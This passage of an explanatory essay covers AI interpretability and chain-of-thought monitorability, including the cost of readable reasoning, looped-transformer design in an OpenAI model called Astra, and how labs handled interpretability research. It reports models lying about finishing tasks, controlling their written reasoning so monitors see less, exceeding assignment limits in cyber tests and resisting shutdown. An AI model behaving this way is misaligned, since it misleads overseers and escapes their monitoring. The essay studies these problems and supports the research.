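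One of the exceptions resembles the coding assistant that misreports its tests. In a set of environments called Flaky-tools, the model lacked the tools or information it needed, and the researchers checked whether it lied about finishing the task. Some of these lies didn't show up in the chain of thought, probably because they were simple enough that the model didn't have to reason about them in writing. A company could pay for longer reasoning throughout its product and still miss these lies.

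To measure the tax itself, OpenAI pre-trained a family of models, using about a hundred times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. It then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much a model writes before it answers. This let the researchers compare the monitorability of small and large models at the same level of ability.

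OpenAI found that a developer running a large model at low reasoning effort could usually replace it with a smaller model at higher effort. The smaller model could match the larger one's ability and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power overall. If the developer instead spent that extra computing power on longer reasoning by the large model, the large model would be slightly more capable than the small one but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls both the extra computing power and the lost capability a "monitorability tax".

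The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's number of weights multiplied by the amount of text it writes, including its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller model has a fifth of the weights but writes ten times as much text, so it needs 1/5 × 10 = 2 times the computing. A company that spends $50 million a year running the larger model for its users would spend $100 million after switching. If it switched only for the tenth of its use that carries serious risk, such as agents that can alter the company's own code, it would spend an extra $5 million a year.

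The delay may matter more to customers than the extra expense does to the company. A smaller model writes each word faster, but probably not ten times faster, so users would wait longer. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others, possibly by chance. The ability scores come from mathematics, science and coding, which the models had trained on, and the trade-off could look different on less familiar work. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate sacrifice can bring a large improvement under favourable conditions, but it can't reliably predict the trade-off in a commercial product.

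Developers may be able to pay less for monitorability by having the model reason further only in sessions they decide to inspect. OpenAI asked the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", and showed the monitor the reasoning that followed. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question, so the method still depends on readable reasoning.

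Further training might also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep in its chain of thought the distinctions that affect its output. The researchers first made models harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning or training them against a monitor, and the method then restored much of the lost monitorability. It also made unaltered models easier to monitor. A developer would pay for this training once per model instead of with every answer, which makes a large difference in cost for a widely used product.

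Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, has so far added little to the interpretability tax. Many researchers feared that it would gradually make the chain of thought less informative. OpenAI followed two of its frontier training runs and found no material decline, though it warns that much larger runs could have a different effect. So for models that reason in text, a developer did not have to give up this training to keep the reasoning readable. That changes if a rival design can reason well without writing, which became the issue with Astra.

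### Are ordinary networks already readable?

All these costs would need to be reassessed if ordinary models were readable without special design. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 that they mostly are. He claimed that the field misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

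Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He and other researchers had cited it as proof that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily. He now says it detects a V shape that both share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that it still detects cats and cars.

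In the general pattern, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related things as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who sees only the end result, the pairing of "iy" with "do it yourself" looks accidental.

His most relevant result on the cost of interpretability comes from retraining InceptionV1. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. He then added ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep networks learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, he could interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. If this is right, the changes that improved learning also made the model easier to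 interpret.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata audited Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but has left the details for a technical paper. The percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single job, and he warns against taking them as precise.

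Commentators have compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The blog thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and from weaker tools. According to the Hindustan Times, when Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large increase, but the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable had also changed.

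Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. The objection is serious because almost any collection of things has something in common if the description is loose enough. Researchers can test a description by using it to predict what else will activate the neuron. The pool table and bullet train examples are encouraging, but they concern one neuron in an old image model.

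*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because researchers could know what activates each neuron without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata's employer sells interpretability, so it benefits if people believe the problem is tractable.

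Independent work supports one part of his case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe a model's computation about as compactly with its own neurons as with features from a sparse autoencoder. About a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects. This suggests that researchers can trace circuits without first paying to train a sparse autoencoder, though it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

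If Cammarata's result held for frontier models, developers could study those models without modifying them or losing performance, so L would be zero and they would have little reason to use weight sparsity. AI agents could do much of the labelling, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional notes. Suppose a frontier model has ten million neurons and an agent can label each pole for ten cents (both figures are invented). Labelling all 20 million poles would cost $2 million, which is small beside the cost of training such a model. The developer would have to repeat the work for each new model, but could use the same labels to investigate deception, cheating and any other behaviour it cared about.

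The map would still leave out combinations of neurons. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that looks harmless by itself but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs, and checking them all at ten cents each would cost $5 trillion. Cammarata replies, in effect, that nobody would need to. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each solved entry narrows down its neighbours, and he expects this to be easier in larger models because their neurons are more specialised. The final cost could be closer to $2 million or to a sum no company would pay, depending on how much understanding some neurons helps explain the others. Nobody has yet tested this on a complete frontier model.

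## What happened when a less readable design promised better performance?

A little over a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, researchers from competing companies warned in a joint paper that AI models might stop reasoning in text that people can read (Korbak et al., 2025). Its 41 authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had to defend Astra in September 2026. They also included several of Astra's critics, among them Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

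Kokotajlo's group had made a more specific forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario it released in April 2025. The scenario describes "neuralese recurrence", in which a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing down its intermediate thoughts. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author worked on the scenario, some people called it misleading to include such a hypothetical technology. One reason to expect neuralese was competition, which some researchers thought might push companies towards models that perform better at the expense of a legible chain of thought (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). Once one company had such a model, executives elsewhere would have to choose between giving up readable reasoning and falling behind.

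In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) named two conditions that make monitoring possible. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of that reasoning even when prompted to. He worried most about a move to other designs that reason in activations. Both conditions are weaker in Astra than in earlier models.

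### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once for each word it writes, and today's frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

Recurrent depth is a design that passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a model has four layers and runs the middle two three times:

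1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

Four layers now do eight steps of work. In general, if a layers run once and b layers run k times, the number of steps per word is

d = a + bk

which here is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

Opaque serial depth measures how many computing steps in a row a model can take without writing anything readable. If each layer counts as one step, it equals d for a looped model. For reasoning that takes 1,000 steps, a model with a depth of 100 needs at least ten passes, so it has to write something down at least nine times. At a depth of 200 it needs to write only four times, and at 1,000 it can finish without writing anything.

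The models in *AI 2027* send the result of each full pass back to the first layer and continue from there, with no fixed limit on the number of passes. After 1,000 passes through 100 layers, such a model would have taken 100,000 steps in a row without writing any readable text.

Developers have a reason to let models pass along activations instead of text, because text carries much less information. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 5,000 activations, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. A model won't use all of that capacity, but it loses detail whenever it has to turn its activations into words.

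Training is the main obstacle to unlimited recurrence. Models learn to reason step by step partly from human writing, in which people try an idea, find a fault in it and try another. There is no comparable record of reasoning in activations. Astral Codex Ten concludes that developers can't currently train a model to solve a whole problem this way. Limited looping avoids this obstacle because the model still writes a chain of thought and uses the loops to do more work between words.

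### Better performance from a smaller model

Looping saves memory because the model reuses its weights. If each layer has five billion one-byte weights, a model with 200 separate layers needs 1,000 gigabytes to store them. A model that runs each of its 100 layers twice needs 500 gigabytes, so its weights fit on about half as many chips. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a well-made looped model might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers.

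Looping saves no computing on a single word, because the chips still carry out 200 steps for each one. It can save computing on the whole answer if the model writes less. A model that takes 100 steps for each of 1,000 words of reasoning uses 100,000 steps. If looping doubles the steps per word but the model needs only 400 words, the total falls to 80,000. The 20 per cent saving depends on leaving out 600 words that a monitor could have read. This is the monitorability tax in reverse, since the developer saves money by making the reasoning shorter. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of frontier models when Astra appeared.

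Estimates of how much looping improves ability differ widely. Astral Codex Ten asked Anthropic's model Fable to compare looping with adding real layers. Fable estimated that doubling the layers by looping would add 0.03 of a model generation, where one generation is a step like GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that doubling the real layers would add about 0.25. The difference makes sense because a new layer can store more knowledge, while a repeated layer only applies the same knowledge again. But an AI model's guess is weak evidence, and this one is hard to reconcile with the claim that a looped model reasons nearly as well as one twice its size.

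The disagreement matters for the decision rule. If looping adds little, a developer that refuses it loses few customers (a small L), and companies could agree to avoid it at low cost. If looping halves the memory needed for the same ability, refusing it could be very expensive.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing one anonymous source, that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim, the source had "knowledge of Astra's development" and identified the technique as recurrent depth.

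OpenAI's response came close to confirming the report. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, although he left the details of the design for later. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was still discussing the architecture as a rumour on 9 September, and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

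In OpenAI's defence, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is far from the unlimited recurrence in *AI 2027* and still has to write out much of its reasoning on hard problems.

But outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI never said how many layers GPT-4 had. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. Even a doubling could matter a great deal for moderately difficult work. A model whose depth doubled from 100 to 200, for example, would no longer need to write anything down to solve a problem that takes 150 steps.

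One independent test points in this direction. Understanding AI reports that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. As a hypothetical example, if Fable 5.1 solved 20 per cent of a set of tasks this way, its odds would be 0.25. Astra's would be 2.15, so it would solve about 68 per cent. A gap of this size would let Astra do many tasks without writing out its reasoning, where other models would have to write out theirs.

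The best evidence of a decline comes from OpenAI, which had no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem in its new flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has more than 25 pages on monitorability. Understanding AI quotes its finding of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

The card also covers Korbak's second condition, that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning. OpenAI measures controllability, which is how often a model succeeds when a prompt tells it to change the way it writes its chain of thought. A high score is undesirable because it means that a monitor can place less trust in the text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), from a set of more than 13,000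 tasks:

| Model | Share of instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures measure an ability and don't establish that Astra uses it to deceive anyone. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the checks relied partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from weaker monitoring.

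Astra's chain of thought still has some use. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity tasks, it often acknowledged the limits of its assignment in its reasoning before going beyond them, so anyone reading that reasoning would have had a chance to notice.

### Did OpenAI cross a line?

Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His greatest worry is that developers will extend the technique until all or nearly all of a model's reasoning is hidden, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence and eliminate monitorability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought legislation might be needed to stop laboratories from racing to the bottom.

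Many of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Several experts told Kahn that other companies were likely to copy OpenAI and go further, and he quotes Kokotajlo on this point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

The industry's published recommendations were less strict than a red line. Korbak and colleagues asked developers only to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. In January 2026, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned that future design choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor reasoning. It recommended that companies develop and publish tests of monitorability. OpenAI did publish such tests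 for Astra, and the results were unflattering. Critics instead accuse the company of breaking an informal understanding that no company would give up readable reasoning for performance. Such an understanding is hard to enforce because each company can decide how much loss of readability is acceptable.

The defence implied by Pachocki's number is that limited looping is no worse than adding layers, which developers have always done. Astral Codex Ten argues that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody complained that the extra layers let the model do more between words. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra takes the equivalent of 180 steps. A competitor could have built a model with 180 real layers without announcing it, and a person reading that model's chain of thought would be in the same position as someone reading Astra's. On this view, safety depends on the total depth, however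 the developer achieves it.

That is a good argument about a single model, but it overlooks a difference in cost. With real layers, a developer that wants ten times the depth has to train and store about ten times as many weights. With loops, it can run the same weights ten times. It still pays for the computing. On a fixed budget, more steps per word leave room for fewer words, so past some point further looping makes answers worse. Astral Codex Ten reasons that OpenAI must have found that point at two to four loops. But the point depends on prices and training methods. If either improves, more looping could become profitable, and the cost of storing extra layers would no longer limit how deep a company makes its model.

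A different defence is that readable reasoning was always too fragile to rely on. Its supporters had warned from the beginning that it could disappear, and a company that bases its safety plan on it may be unprepared if it does. Pachocki expected monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Three days after the release, he published an essay in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). According to a forum post summarising the essay, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, chain-of-thought monitoring is gradually becoming less effective, and enforcing safety standards will take international coordination. Fragility justifies working on alternatives, but it is a poor reason to speed up the loss of readable reasoning before those alternatives are ready.

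Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI that cannot be monitored. Pachocki also said that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of OpenAI's research.

The dispute became more bitter around the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 paper. They had been pressing inside OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. Korbak believes he lost his job for raising such concerns. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to speaking out about safety. The researchers dispute this, and according to Understanding AI, outsiders cannot tell which account is true. The three then argued in an open letter that as long as companies rely on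 monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

### Was the design responsible?

Astra differs from earlier models in other ways besides its loops. A more capable model might need to write less whatever its design, just as an experienced accountant can do sums in her head that a trainee has to write down. If general ability is the main reason for the shorter written reasoning, an agreement to avoid looping would preserve little readable reasoning.

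OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studies two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. These proxies closely match Korbak's conditions.

Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with "some architectural changes" and with lower perplexity in the base model. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The finding about architectural changes supports Pachocki's critics, but the finding about perplexity supports his view that the problem extends beyond architecture, because lowering perplexity is a basic aim of almost every developer.

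The second proxy, a model's ability to control its chain of thought, has different causes. Reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models can both increase it. This complicates OpenAI's earlier finding that two large reinforcement-learning runs caused no material decline in monitorability, but both results can be true. A model may get better at following instructions about its reasoning without changing how it reasons when it has no such instructions.

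The controllability figures in the system card suggest that looping was not the only cause. The score rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Understanding AI says OpenAI introduced looping only with Astra. If so, something else had already made models better at controlling their reasoning. Looping is a more plausible cause of Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, since it directly increases how much the model can compute before writing each word.

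A company may also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it mistakenly graded the chain of thought while training several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. Grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, even if it doesn't reflect what the model actually does. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from these mistakes, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

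To find out how much of Astra's decline is due to looping, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an equally capable model trained the same way but without loops. Building one at full size would be extremely expensive, but smaller pairs of models could give an estimate. Both the design and general progress probably contributed, in unknown proportions.

OpenAI calls its two measures "imperfect proxies". Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits this expectation, since it is harder to monitor than the original in some tests. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on his blog thezvi, that he sees no sign of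 a plan to reverse the trend.

### What could take the place of written reasoning?

OpenAI says it is investigating other ways to monitor its models, including reading their activations. A probe could in principle work on a looped model, since the activations exist whether or not the model writes anything. But a probe looks for one property its makers chose in advance, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. For example, an agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its peers were using an exploit it knew to be out of scope.

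The wider field of mechanistic interpretability is not ready to replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Understanding AI judges that the field has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising a model's behaviour. Monitors can also examine a model's actions and final answers, but this gave only middling results in OpenAI's tests of December 2025. Combining these methods should catch more than any one of them, but a company that lets the chain of thought deteriorate is losing its most informative source before it has a comparable replacement.

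It may be possible to train some of the lost monitorability back in. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought C. If a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, H(Y) is one bit. The chain of thought provides that whole bit if a reader can predict the decision from it with certainty, and none of it if the reasoning doesn't help. The method needs no labelled examples. It also needs no monitor to train against, so it avoids rewarding the model for fooling one.

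The researchers' successes so far don't show that the method would work on a frontier model with recurrent depth. A more informative text could still leave out steps the model carries out inside its loops, because predicting an answer takes less information than explaining how the model reached it.

### What competition explains

Recurrent depth has clear commercial appeal, but OpenAI's motive for adopting it is inferred. Hashim points out that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and The Information linked it to better performance. Inc. Russia lists the desire to save computing power among the causes of declining transparency. None of these is a statement from OpenAI that it accepted less readable reasoning to cut costs or stay ahead of a rival.

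OpenAI also has private reasons to preserve some readability, so its choice was not simply whether to keep or drop it. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it makes that a system is safe enough to train or use. After the Hugging Face attack, it invested heavily in monitoring its agents' chains of thought as they work. G in the decision rule is therefore well above zero.

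The rule can be applied one loop at a time. In an invented example, one extra pass through the layers adds $60 million to a company's profit, makes its monitoring worth $20 million less and causes $100 million of expected harm, of which the company bears $10 million. The company adds the pass because the $60 million gain exceeds its own $30 million cost. It would not add another pass that had the same costs but brought in only $20 million. Someone who counted all the harm would reject even the first pass, because its total cost is $120 million. A company can therefore care about monitorability, limit its use of looping and still loop more than is best for society. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern, although nobody knows the real numbers.

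The wish for a cheaper model also doesn't prove that competition caused the change, since a monopolist would want to save on memory and computing too. Competition adds pressure when a company fears losing customers to a rival that has already made the change, but OpenAI appears to have made it first.

The behaviour of OpenAI's rivals is therefore a better test of the prediction. Mynet, citing TechCrunch, repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. That is third-hand, and it doesn't show that either company has released a model that uses looping. Fable 5.1 is much less likely to reason without a chain of thought, which suggests that Anthropic had not released a model with the same ability by September, though it doesn't rule out a looped design. Raschka describes published research on looping, so these companies and developers of open-weight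 models, whose weights anyone can download, could try it without OpenAI's secrets. If they adopt looping after losing customers to Astra, the evidence for competitive pressure will be much stronger than it is from OpenAI's decision alone.

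## What have AI laboratories done with their interpretability teams and findings?

A design choice by OpenAI made Astra's reasoning harder to read. A company can also lose interpretability earlier, if it underfunds the research, keeps the findings to itself or ignores them when it releases a model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made public decisions about interpretability research since 2023, for quite different reasons.

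### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The team's task was much broader than interpretability, so its history is only indirect evidence about the field. But companies rarely quantify their commitments to safety research, and this figure let outsiders compare the promise with what the team received.

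The 20 per cent promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company could spread that contribution over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 400 by 2027 (invented figures), the promised 20 units would be 5 per cent of the later total. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the effort, so the Superalignment team could not necessarily claim the whole 20 per cent.

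Even so, the team seems to have received far less computing power than it expected. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never allocated the promised computing power, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

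These accounts overlap because Quartz drew on Fortune's reporting, which relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. The four-year promise still had three years left, but that would not explain why OpenAI kept turning down requests in the first year.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded it into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes Leike as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

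By August, the safety researchers Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills had also left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Bills had helped develop a method in which one language model describes what a feature inside another responds to, and researchers at Google DeepMind later used a version of it. Wu continued interpretability work at Anthropic, where he co-wrote a 2026 paper on turning activations into text.

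Nobody in these accounts says that the team's research had failed. Leike says that products came first, which fits the theory that competition displaces safety work. However, he was a party to the dispute, and the reports do not include OpenAI's reasons for refusing the chips. The evidence most strongly supports the view that people left because of a disagreement over priorities.

OpenAI continued to fund and publish interpretability research afterwards. Its researchers built the weight-sparse transformers of late 2025 and later developed tests of monitorability. The company published unflattering results from such tests when it released Astra, and it says it is looking into monitoring models through their activations. Its more recent losses are in the models themselves and in its staff, after the disputed dismissal of three monitorability researchers.

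### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority in 2025. The team published the experiments behind that decision, so outsiders can judge the reasons for it.

Smith and colleagues had expected autoencoders to do well at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. A probe that reads all of a model's activations can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and the researchers thought a detector restricted to a few readable features would be less likely to do so.

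They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse). Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, a prompt might quote a dangerous request but ask only how many words the request contained.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder detectors did worse, and training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

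Another experiment suggested why. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's score dropped by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by about 0.05 on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the probe needed to recognise new disguises.

The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped improve the probes' training data. Early on, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could score well by relying on punctuation. The team removed this and similar flaws before training the probes. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the flaws in other ways, given more time.

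They called the results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They were persuaded because other projects had also found autoencoders disappointing, including for making models forget information and for steering their behaviour. One of these parallel studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues, was not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separately found that linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deception, but Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

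### Scientific selection or commercial pressure?

At the end of November 2025, the team announced a broader change. It had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards problems on which it could measure progress. Researchers now choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a task on today's models that stands in for it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a task that tests what they think they have found.

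In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of how years of work on autoencoders had not produced the best tool for an important problem. Autoencoders did no better at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested than a much simpler method, which took the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it.

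Google DeepMind admits to "significant tactical errors" in its account of the change. The team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, and had learned little about whether they were useful for anything else. It also thought that very capable AI might arrive within two to five years, so it particularly valued research that would produce useful results in that time. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

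Commercial pressure could have produced a similar change, since a company also prefers research with measurable and early benefits. Some of the team's work has helped Google's products. Kramár and colleagues reported that their best probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks as well as a language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two, using the probe to clear requests with very low scores and flag those with very high ones, and the language model to examine only the rest. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

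But much of the team's chosen work has no obvious customer. It has studied why models resist being shut down, and it tests whether researchers can find hidden goals implanted in models. The team also has not abandoned autoencoders, which it says are still useful for exploring a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which the team released in December, is a free collection of interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, for every model in the Gemma 3 family.

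Researchers outside the company made similar choices. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the parallel study's first two authors, also moved to other methods. Kantamneni worked on turning activations into text at Anthropic, and Engels worked on probes at Google DeepMind. On balance, the decision about autoencoders looks like an ordinary scientific choice between methods. Cost did matter, since Smith and colleagues wrote that even several successes might not justify the expense of training and developing autoencoders. But scientists with a fixed budget have to make that judgement whether or not their employer has rivals.

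The case is less clear for the wider turn towards measurable problems, because no quick test can show whether basic research will produce useful results. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that this style of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. If the first commenter is right, the team could miss valuable findings for sincere reasons, even without commercial pressure.

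### Limits on what DeepMind publishes

The evidence of commercial pressure on publication is more direct. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. The new rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques.

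DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

Interpretability findings could easily fall under both restrictions, as a paper on the probe for the invented coding assistant would. But the interpretability team has kept publishing despite the reported rules. In its January 2026 paper on Gemini's probes, the team acknowledges that determined attackers can still get past them, which is a weakness in a product that Google sells. The team has also released tools that anyone can use. Some sensitive work therefore gets through, but outsiders can't count the papers that DeepMind delayed or that researchers decided not to write.

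DeepMind may also have lost staff because of the rules. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers and engineers through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. Current and former employees also mention DeepMind's growing focus on commercialising Gemini, low morale and better offers elsewhere. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic.

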